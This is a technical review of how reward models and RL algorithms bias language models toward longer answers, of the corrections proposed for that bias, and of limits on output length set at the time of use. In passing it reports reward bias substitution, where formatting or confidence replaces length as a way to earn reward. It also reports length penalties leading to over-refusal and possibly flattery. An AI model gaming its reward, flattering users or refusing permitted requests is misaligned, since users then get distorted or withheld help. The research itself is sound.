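Training fits the sum of the quality and length heads' scores to the preference labels while keeping the quality score as uncorrelated with length as possible. Developers then discard the length head and train the language model on the quality score alone.

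A cheaper option is to fit a straight line to the rewards of a set of answers and subtract it:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $g$ is the slope of the line. Both methods remove whatever rises in step with length, earned or not. If 100 extra words add 0.2 to an answer's real quality and the annotators' taste for length adds another 0.3, the slope is 0.5 per 100 words and the correction removes all of it.

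The relation may not be a straight line, either. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that rewards rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve flattened and sometimes fell slightly. Their method learns the curve. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network $f(\ell)$ to predict its rewards from length alone by maximising the correlation $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$. Finally, they train the reward model further with the loss

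$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + |\rho(r, f(\ell))|$$

The first term keeps the reward consistent with the labels, and the second pushes the reward's correlation with the length curve towards zero. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve adjusts as the reward changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary reward model agreed with the label 80.7% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 56.9% of the time when it was the shorter one. After the correction, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. They take the smaller difference as a sign that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% and 0%. But a perfect reward model wouldn't necessarily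 score equally on both groups. If longer answers really are better more often, a good reward model would favour them in close cases, and so be right more often when the longer answer was preferred.

Training on these rewards gives more persuasive evidence. Zhao and colleagues relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model and ran DPO on the new labels. Answers averaged 254 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 227 with a linear length penalty, 244 with ODIN and 174 with the learned curve. The learned curve also gave the highest win rate against the model before DPO, 67.3% compared with 61.7% for the ordinary reward model. That figure is not corrected for the AI judge's preference for length, which would have counted against the shorter answers, so much of the removed text was probably of little use. Zhao and colleagues still doubt that reward should have zero correlation with length, because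 people often have good reasons to want detail.

A correction can also reduce the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) that subtracts a smooth curve from the finished reward scores. They used five reward models, each picking the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones the reward model has to choose between, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For four of the five models, this within-prompt correlation was negative after the correction, so they tended to score shorter answers higher. On school mathematics problems, the share of one model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

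They had better results with a method that some of the same researchers developed in *One Bias After Another*. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates them, and removes it. This brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five models. The answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it for four of the models, but lost for the fifth, with a win rate of 46.2%.

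### Length terms in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the correction has to go into its loss. Write $u$ for the difference between the DPO rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Two of the methods add a length term $b$:

$$-\log \sigma(u + b)$$

In R-DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced, the term grows with the difference in tokens:

$$b = \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

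When the longer answer wins, $b$ already accounts for part of the win, so the pair changes the model less. A pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(-u-b)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training if there is no length term. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a gap of 200 tokens, this value falls to 0.27 if the longer answer won and rises to 0.73 if the shorter one did. If longer answers win 73% of such pairs, the pairs they win and the pairs they lose have equal total influence (0.73 × 0.27 in both cases).

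At a gap of 400 tokens, wins by longer and shorter answers no longer balance. Each win by a longer answer has an influence of 0.12, and each win by a shorter answer has 0.88. If longer answers still win 73% of the time, the wins by shorter answers have 2.7 times as much total influence. R-DPO relies on annotators' bias toward longer answers growing steadily with each extra token, but in MultiPref it barely grows. *BA-DPO* reports that the log-odds of the longer answer winning are 0.91 when it has at least 1.25 times as many words as the shorter one, and only 1.05 when it has at least three times as many.

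SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, has no length term. It samples the longer answer's tokens so that both answers contribute the same number of terms to DPO's reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad |S| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

where $S$ is the set of sampled positions. This would be enough if the bias came only from the number of terms. It does nothing about labels that favour longer answers.

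BA-DPO learns the size of the bias during training:

$$b = \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival, and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\theta$ is the annotators' bias in log-odds. It can be one number for everyone, or an average plus an adjustment for each annotator. After training, developers keep the language model and discard $\theta$.

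*BA-DPO* compares the methods on MultiPref, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's average answer and 68 to the larger one's. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens, the share of DPO's increase it removed, and an accuracy gap in percentage points. The gap is how much more accurately the trained model's DPO reward predicted new votes on pairs with a large length difference than on pairs of similar length. A positive gap suggests the reward still favours length.

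| Method | 0.5B: length, removed, gap | 8B: length, removed, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289, –, – | 310, –, – |
| DPO | 385, 0%, 12.6 | 378, 0%, 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341, 45%, 1.9 | 344, 50%, 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, adjusted per annotator | 335, 51%, 0.1 | 347, 46%, 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311, 77%, −4.0 | 317, 89%, −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421, −38%, 8.8 | 383, −7%, 6.1 |

R-DPO shortened answers the most, but its gap became negative at both model sizes, meaning that its reward now favoured the shorter answer. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the strength Park and colleagues published, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO. Its reward then matched only 28.7% of the votes on pairs with a large length difference, close to the roughly 27% that always choosing the shorter answer would match.

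SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at 0.5 billion parameters and about the same at 8 billion, so the number of terms can't have been the main cause of the lengthening here.

BA-DPO came closest to a gap of zero, but this is a modest achievement because the small model had learned little from the votes apart from length. On pairs of similar length, its reward predicted only about 52% of the votes, barely above chance, and ordinary DPO did no better. BA-DPO also left about half of the added tokens in place, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they were useful. The 8-billion-parameter AI judge didn't help, since it ranked the methods in order of answer length.

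### When another bias takes its place

In the run where R-DPO's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. The annotators had favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, so when longer answers no longer raised the reward, formatting was another way to do so. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

The calculation for RLHF in the previous section can be extended to show how it happens. Suppose the reward adds $c_1$ for each standard deviation of length and $c_2$ for each standard deviation of expressed confidence, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$ in the original model's answers. With a KL weight of $\beta$, training moves average confidence by

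$$\frac{c_2 + \rho\, c_1}{\beta}$$

standard deviations. Removing the reward for length changes this by $-\rho c_1/\beta$. If hedged answers tend to be longer, $\rho$ is negative and confidence goes up. With $\rho = -0.3$ and both $c_1$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.1, it ends up 0.3 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four runs at each of three values of $\lambda$. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. The models also stated how likely their TriviaQA answers were to be right. The last column shows how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where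 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Penalty | Tokens | MMLU | TriviaQA | Stated confidence | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% | 0.71 |
| λ = 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% | 0.72 |
| λ = 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% | 0.71 |
| λ = 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty made the models less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect. The study tested sycophancy by checking whether the models abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it, and they didn't become significantly more likely to do so.

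It is less clear that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from additional wrong answers. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model scored confident answers higher during these runs. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens, and $\lambda = 4$ reversed that, with changes in accuracy and confidence too small to separate clearly from chance. The clear harm appeared at $\lambda = 8$, where the penalty did more than cancel the length bias and made answers shorter than before training.

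Length penalties may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty refused too many requests. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Pressure to be brief could therefore favour flattery, although their own training runs showed no clear sign of this.

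Developers can't rule out substitution by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. The correlation $\rho$ in the formula depends on the language model they later train, which such a test doesn't involve. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models for which the same correction to the same reward gives identical results on the fixed test. After training, two of the models are better and two are worse, and one in each pair also has more of a different bias. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none had reported enough to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend running the training from at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

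### How much of the preference for length is earned?

*BA-DPO* proves that preference labels can't answer this question on their own. Let $a$ be the part of the length effect that reflects real quality and $\theta$ the part that is the annotators' shared bias. For two answers whose quality is otherwise $q_1$ and $q_2$, the log-odds that the first one wins are

$$q_1 - q_2 + (a + \theta)(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

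The labels depend only on the sum $a + \theta$. If the sum is 1, they fit equally well whether the preference for length reflects only quality ($a = 1$) or only bias ($a = 0$). But the trained models would be very different, because training multiplies the odds of a long version over a short one by $e^{a/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000 if $a = 1$ and 1 if $a = 0$.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would comparing annotators, which shows only how much they differ. If the sum is 1.5 for one annotator and 0.5 for another, the first favors length more, but either could be closer to the truth.

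In practice, whether $\theta$ or the language model absorbs the shared preference depends on details of the training. The BA-DPO experiments started $\theta$ at zero and gave it a much higher learning rate than the language model, so $\theta$ absorbed most of the preference first. Another version used the same labels but gave each of the 227 annotators a separate bias parameter, with no shared average. Those parameters moved more slowly, and only 17% of the added length disappeared.

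Comparing pairs of answers edited to have the same content but different lengths would provide some of the missing evidence. If an editor keeps every fact and argument and changes only the wording, any preference between the two versions must be for length or style. The legal experiment that reversed the lengths of answers didn't hold the content fixed.

Even pairs edited to differ in length but not content measure only the sum $a + \theta$. To treat the whole preference as bias, researchers would have to assume that extra words without extra content have no value, so that $a = 0$. That assumption is reasonable for padding, but less so when a beginner needs a slower explanation. *BA-DPO* suggests using a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Their $\theta$ would be zero, so their judgments would measure $a$ directly. Researchers could also measure quality without asking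 for a preference, for example by testing whether readers can complete a task after reading the short or the long version.

This evidence would have to cover different kinds of prompts, because extra length can be useful in a contract summary but not in an answer about the time in Tokyo. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bu and colleagues' own method already analyses each prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it.

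## Why do responses grow when only correct answers are rewarded?

In RLVR, responses can grow because longer reasoning reaches the correct answer more often. They can also grow because some training formulas penalize long wrong answers less than short ones. The balance depends on the algorithm and the task, and in some training runs responses get much shorter.

### Growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The reward in RLVR is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Yet when the company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, directly from a base model, the model's responses grew longer throughout training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that people often take this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work.

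Their own tests cast some doubt on that reading. They gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, and it already wrote remarks such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero wrote such remarks more often, but they weren't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

### When longer reasoning earns more reward

A model can use a longer chain of thought to check a result or try another method. If longer responses to the same question are correct more often, RLVR will make the model write longer responses, even though the reward has no term for length.

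The stop-token calculation for DPO also applies here. If the stop probability is a constant 0.005, training on a response of $T$ tokens changes the stop token's score in proportion to $1 - 0.005T$ times the response's weight, which is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. A correct answer of 300 tokens and a wrong one of 100 therefore both lower the score, so the model writes longer responses.

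The training questions therefore affect response length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on two sets of questions. Responses got shorter with a set of mostly scientific questions with charts and diagrams. They got longer when the researchers added about 17,000 maths problems, which they say need more complex reasoning. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so it can't explain this difference alone. It may have contributed, though, since harder questions also produce more wrong answers.

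Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right on a set of maths problems and 11,519 when it was wrong. This does not necessarily mean that longer reasoning is unhelpful, because hard problems can cause both long responses and mistakes. The effect of training on length depends on whether the longer of two responses to the same problem is more likely to be correct.

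### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to a question and gives each response $y_i$ an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then maximises the average, over the whole group, of

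$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function stops the update from moving the token's probability further away once this ratio is too far from 1. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

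The length bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides a response's advantage by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000, so training discourages the long wrong answer less. Among correct answers, the same division gives each token of a shorter answer more encouragement.

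Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so the total is the same. This is true of the value of $J_i$, but training follows its gradient. Ignoring clipping, the update for one response is

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

The ordinary policy gradient, which is the gradient of the average reward, uses $A_i$ instead of $A_i/|y_i|$. Dividing by length therefore gives the 1,000-token answer a tenth of the weight of the 100-token one, regardless of how many terms the sum has.

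Suppose a model whose stop probability is always 0.005 gives two wrong answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Without division by length, they change the stop token's score by −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. Dividing by length makes the changes −0.005 and +0.0017, so the score falls and wrong answers get longer. Two correct answers of the same lengths would raise the score by the same amount.

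The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pressure towards longer wrong answers roughly equals the pressure towards shorter correct ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues therefore think the bias has only a modest effect in GRPO. But average length can still rise, because a correct answer of 500 tokens has little room to shrink, while a wrong one can grow by thousands of tokens.

### Removing the division by length

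Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It replaces $1/|y_i|$ with a constant, such as one divided by the maximum response length, so every token in every response has the same weight. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

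When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on maths problems with the GRPO and Dr. GRPO formulas, responses grew and rewards rose at first under both. Once rewards began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. On five sets of test questions, Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter, and accuracy was about the same with either formula.

In a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised accuracy and length together. Dr. GRPO avoided much of the extra length, which could easily be mistaken for a model learning to reason at length. Models trained with the corrected formula can still become much more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, up from 16.7% before training.

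These results are good evidence that the formula causes some of the growth, especially in wrong answers. They don't separate the effects of the two corrections, though, because Dr. GRPO makes both at once.

Switching to PPO isn't enough to avoid the length bias. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source versions they checked do. They suspect that programmers kept this step from pretraining, where packed windows all have the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

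### How PPO can lengthen wrong answers

PPO spreads the reward over the tokens differently from GRPO. A second network, the value network, estimates at each token how much reward the response will eventually earn. The difference between one estimate and the next is an error $\delta_t$, and at the last token this error is the actual reward minus the final estimate. A token's advantage adds up the errors from that point on:

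$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, often 0.95, reduces the influence of later errors. (It is separate from PPO's discount on future rewards, which developers usually switch off for language models.)

Fatemi and colleagues prove that for $\lambda$ below 1, a response of $T$ tokens has an average loss proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

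where $R$ is the error at the last token and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error anywhere else. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = -0.5$, the first term is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. A longer wrong answer has a smaller loss. If $R$ is positive the loss is negative, and a shorter response makes it lower still.

A smaller loss doesn't by itself make a model write more, because PPO doesn't choose among responses by their loss. The way $\lambda$ assigns blame is a more direct explanation. About 95% of the blame for a wrong answer falls on its last 60 tokens, including the stop token. With a constant stop probability of 0.005, a long response changes the stop token's score in proportion to

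$$R\,(1 - 0.005 \times 20) = 0.9R$$

whatever its length, where 20 is $1/(1-\lambda)$. A negative $R$ therefore makes stopping less likely every time, even if the formula doesn't divide by $T$.

The proof assumes that the reward comes only at the end, that the software averages the loss over the response, and that $R$ has the same sign as the reward. The last assumption may fail during training. If a model always gets −0.5 on a problem, the value network should learn to predict −0.5, and $R$ should shrink towards zero. The errors elsewhere also have to be very small. For the 10,000-token response above, they could outweigh the effect of length if they all had the same sign and were each larger than 0.00005.

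To test the prediction, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. Responses grew as the loss fell. They take this as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth, but by their formula the loss would fall whenever responses got longer, whatever the cause. The more important result is that responses grew even though longer reasoning earned no correct answers.

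On problems that the model sometimes solved, by contrast, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. This happened with both PPO and GRPO on all three sets of four competition problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time.

They then trained two reasoning models with PPO on eight maths problems, without a length penalty. Across four tests, the smaller model's average response fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 and the larger one's from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy on the three maths tests fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

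Under GRPO, a problem that the model never solves can't lengthen responses in this way, because all the rewards in the group are equal and every advantage is zero. Groups with equal rewards are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both correct and wrong responses.

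### When responses get shorter

GSPO, or group sequence policy optimisation, is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the responses. The exponent $1/|y_i|$ has the same effect as GRPO's division by length. Yet when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model with each method and kept everything else the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

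They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses, and developers usually let probabilities rise further than they can fall. Clipping therefore removes more wrong responses than correct ones. The remaining updates come mostly from correct responses, and among these the division favours shorter responses.

The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division by length. With LUSPO, the image-and-text model's responses no longer collapsed. Two text models also wrote longer responses with LUSPO than with GSPO, averaging 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher, at 14.7% instead of 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6% instead of 76.7% for the larger. The reward in these experiments also depended on format and included a small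 deduction for responses near the length limit.

Removing the division by length made responses shorter in GRPO and longer in GSPO. The division's effect on average length depends on whether wrong or correct answers have more influence on the updates.

Plain GRPO can also make responses much shorter. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, used it to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about audio clips. The reward depended mostly on correct answers and slightly on the required format. By the end of training, the average response had shrunk to almost nothing, yet accuracy on one audio test had risen from 65.2% to 75.2%.

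Multiple-choice questions probably encourage shorter responses because a model can earn the full reward by picking the right letter without any reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another model, responses grew out of control and accuracy rose by only another 2 points, to 77.2%.

When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, responses soon fell below 80 tokens, even though every advantage was zero. They attribute this to the KL penalty and suggest that short responses incur less of it. This explanation seems incomplete, because the penalty is zero as long as the model hasn't changed since the start of training.

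### How much of the growth comes from the formula?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the formula is the main cause, because it gives every token in a response an equal share of the credit or blame. They compared training methods on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while its correct answers grew only slightly. A simpler method that learned from both correct and wrong answers had a similar effect. When the model learned only from its correct answers, length stayed roughly constant.

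This supports the view that wrong answers cause much of the growth, but giving every token in a response the same advantage can't be the whole cause, since Dr. GRPO does that too. The comparison changed which answers the model learned from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The model solved 53.6% of the puzzles when it learned only from correct answers, compared with 65.9% when the simpler method used both correct and wrong answers.

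Mu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that wrong answers affect response length in larger models too. They used GRPO to train one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on only the correct responses and another on only the wrong ones. Limiting the output to 8,192 tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score by 1.3 points for the version trained on correct responses and by 3.9 points for the one trained on wrong responses, which suggests that the latter needed longer responses.

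None of these experiments measures exactly how much each cause contributes, but the comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is the best guide. It suggests that the reward accounts for much of the early growth, when accuracy is rising quickly. The formula probably accounts for most of the later growth, when responses get longer with little improvement in accuracy. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Fatemi and colleagues point out that if the formula makes a model continue after a failed attempt, the model may sometimes reach the right answer, and the reward then encourages the longer response.

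It is still uncertain how much each cause contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's responses. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a model with 685 billion parameters, while the comparisons of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used models with 1.5 and 3 billion. A larger model may make better use of extra reasoning, in which case the reward would explain more of the growth.

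## What can limits set at the time of use fix?

An output cap can stop a runaway answer and limit its cost, but it can't make an answer concise. To give a shorter answer that is still complete, the model has to write different text. The settings that get it to do this are less strict than a cap, and most work only as well as the model's training allows.

### Output caps and stop sequences

A cap is an instruction to the software, which stops generating once the output reaches the limit. The model's probabilities stay the same at every step. An answer that would have ended before the cap comes out just as it would have without one, while a longer answer loses everything after the cap, often including its conclusion. (Developers can also cut outputs off during training, where the model can learn from the result.)

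A cap of $B$ tokens reduces the expected length to the first $B$ terms of the earlier sum, $S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_B$. With a constant stop probability of 0.005, a cap of 200 tokens lowers the average from 200 tokens to about 127 and leaves 37% of outputs unfinished. Real answers to a single prompt vary less in length, so a cap below their usual length cuts off nearly all of them. Suppose they average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, or 15% of the mean, which Shi and colleagues found typical of Qwen3-32B. A cap of 800 would save about a fifth of the tokens and cut off roughly nine answers in ten.

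With a reasoning model, a cap can leave the user with no answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer count toward the cap. The reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so the model may reach the cap before it writes any of the visible answer. The customer still pays for the prompt and the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

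A stop sequence is a string of characters that ends the output as soon as it appears. OpenAI's help page on response length gives "6." as an example, which would end a numbered list after the fifth item. This ends the text more cleanly than a cap, but only if the text has a predictable form, since the same string would also cut off a sentence containing "6.5 million". If the model was going to write ten items, the user gets the first five, which are not necessarily the best.

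Caps work well when the rest of the output is worthless anyway, as in a repetition loop.

### Raising the stop token's score

Developers who run a model themselves can add a constant $b$ to the stop token's score at every step. This multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^b$:

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = e^b\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

where $h$ is the old stop probability and $h'$ the new one. A $b$ of 0.69 doubles the odds. If the stop probability is always 0.005, it rises to 0.00995, and the expected length falls from 200 tokens to about 100.

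The output is more likely to end early, but the text doesn't become any more compact. All the other tokens lose probability in the same proportion, so as long as the model continues, it writes the same kind of sentences as before and takes as many words to make each point.

The stop probability is close to zero for most of an answer, so a small $b$ has little effect there, while a large one can cut the answer off too early. Suppose a model has finished one step of a calculation but not reached the result, and the probability of stopping is 0.0001. Increasing that probability to 0.5 takes a $b$ of about 9.2. But the same $b$ would increase a one-in-a-million stop probability in mid-sentence to about 1%. If every token had a 1% chance of ending the output, almost two outputs in three would break off within 100 tokens.

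In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they raised the stop token's score until the average output was 307 tokens, the model got 28.6% of the problems right. With a method that also influences the other tokens, it got 45.6% right at almost the same length.

A small increase in $b$ could still help a model that keeps generating text after it has finished its answer, because the stop probability is already substantial at that point. A negative $b$ makes outputs longer. OpenAI's service has no setting for a minimum length, and OpenAI tells users on its help page to ask for a minimum length in the prompt.

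### Steering every token towards a shorter answer

The better method in that comparison uses a second model, the Length Value Model, to estimate how much text is left. For a text with $l$ tokens to go, the second model learns to predict

$$V = -(1 - \gamma^{\,l})$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.997 for the Qwen2.5 models. The value is −0.78 with 500 tokens left and −0.26 with 100 left, and it approaches 0 at the end. Training needs no human labels. The researchers sample complete answers, so they know how many tokens remained at every position.

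During generation, the second model estimates the value $v(x)$ that would follow each plausible next token $x$. The software then replaces the original probability $p(x)$ with

$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{k\,v(x)}$$

where a larger $k$ favours shorter answers more strongly. With $k = 100$, a token likely to leave 95 more tokens to write gains a factor of about three over one likely to leave 100. The model can therefore take a shorter route to the answer instead of stopping partway along the usual one. "Wait", "think" and "try" often came with a rise in the expected length, and "therefore" and "clearly" with a fall.

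The method's most striking result is on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. At an average of about 200 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got about 63% of answers right with the Length Value Model and about 6% with a plain cap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen could already solve many of the problems in fewer tokens, since they hadn't changed it. But they counted every cut-off answer as wrong, so the 6% mainly reflects how few complete answers fit under the cap.

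They also made a fairer comparison by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve each problem within a certain number of tokens and setting the cap to the same number. The table gives each method's average length and share of correct answers, next to the closest result with the Length Value Model.

| Test | Other method | Other method's result | Length Value Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Raised stop score | 307 tokens, 28.6% | 306 tokens, 45.6% |
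| MATH500 | Request and cap | 333 tokens, 39.7% | 317 tokens, 47.5% |
| MATH500 | Request and cap | 412 tokens, 48.6% | 397 tokens, 50.8% |
| GSM8K | Request and cap | 198 tokens, 81.0% | 192 tokens, 86.3% |
| GSM8K | Request and cap | 211 tokens, 86.9% | 207 tokens, 87.9% |

The advantage over a request combined with a cap was only 1 to 8 percentage points, so most of the gap between 63% and 6% is probably because a cap works poorly on its own. However, the two comparisons used models of different sizes.

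Shortening answers this way also reduced accuracy and slowed generation. On the 2025 AIME competition, steering a larger Qwen3 model cut its average output from 6,595 tokens to 5,611, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Consulting the second model at every step slowed generation by a factor of 4.55. Consulting it only when the main model was less sure of the next token reduced that factor to 1.9, so a user could still wait longer for a shorter answer.

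### Budgets shown to the model

Developers can also tell the model how much it may write. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature for several Claude models that sets a token allowance for a whole task, covering the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and the final text. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation, so the model can take the remaining allowance into account when it predicts the next token. In the documentation's example, the model has an allowance of 100,000 tokens and uses 5,000 in its first turn, leaving 95,000. A tool result of 2,800 tokens and another 4,000 from the model reduce the countdown to 88,200.

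Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Customers who need a firm limit also have to set a cap. The advantage of the budget is that the model can prepare to stop, for example by summarising its findings before it runs out of tokens.

If a budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, attempt only a small part of it, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum it accepts, for a coding task that takes several hours. Claude also responds to the countdown even if it is wrong. If a customer's program subtracts the same tokens twice, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes sooner than it needs to. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget large enough for 99% of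 those tasks. A budget that large would mostly affect unusually long runs.

The documentation has no figures on how closely Claude keeps to its budget, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an outside counter helps. They gave models 360 tasks in English and Chinese and asked for answers of an exact length, from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed the target by 71% on average. When the prompt told it to write its own countdown as it went, the average error rose to 141%. When software instead paused the model at the ends of sentences and inserted the true number of tokens so far, the error was 43% if the model wrote in two stretches and 16% if it wrote in up to eight.

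### Effort and verbosity settings

An effort setting adjusts how much work a model puts into a response without specifying a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and describes the setting as a signal that influences behaviour, not a strict budget. At lower levels, Claude still reasons about difficult problems, but less than at higher ones, and it makes fewer tool calls.

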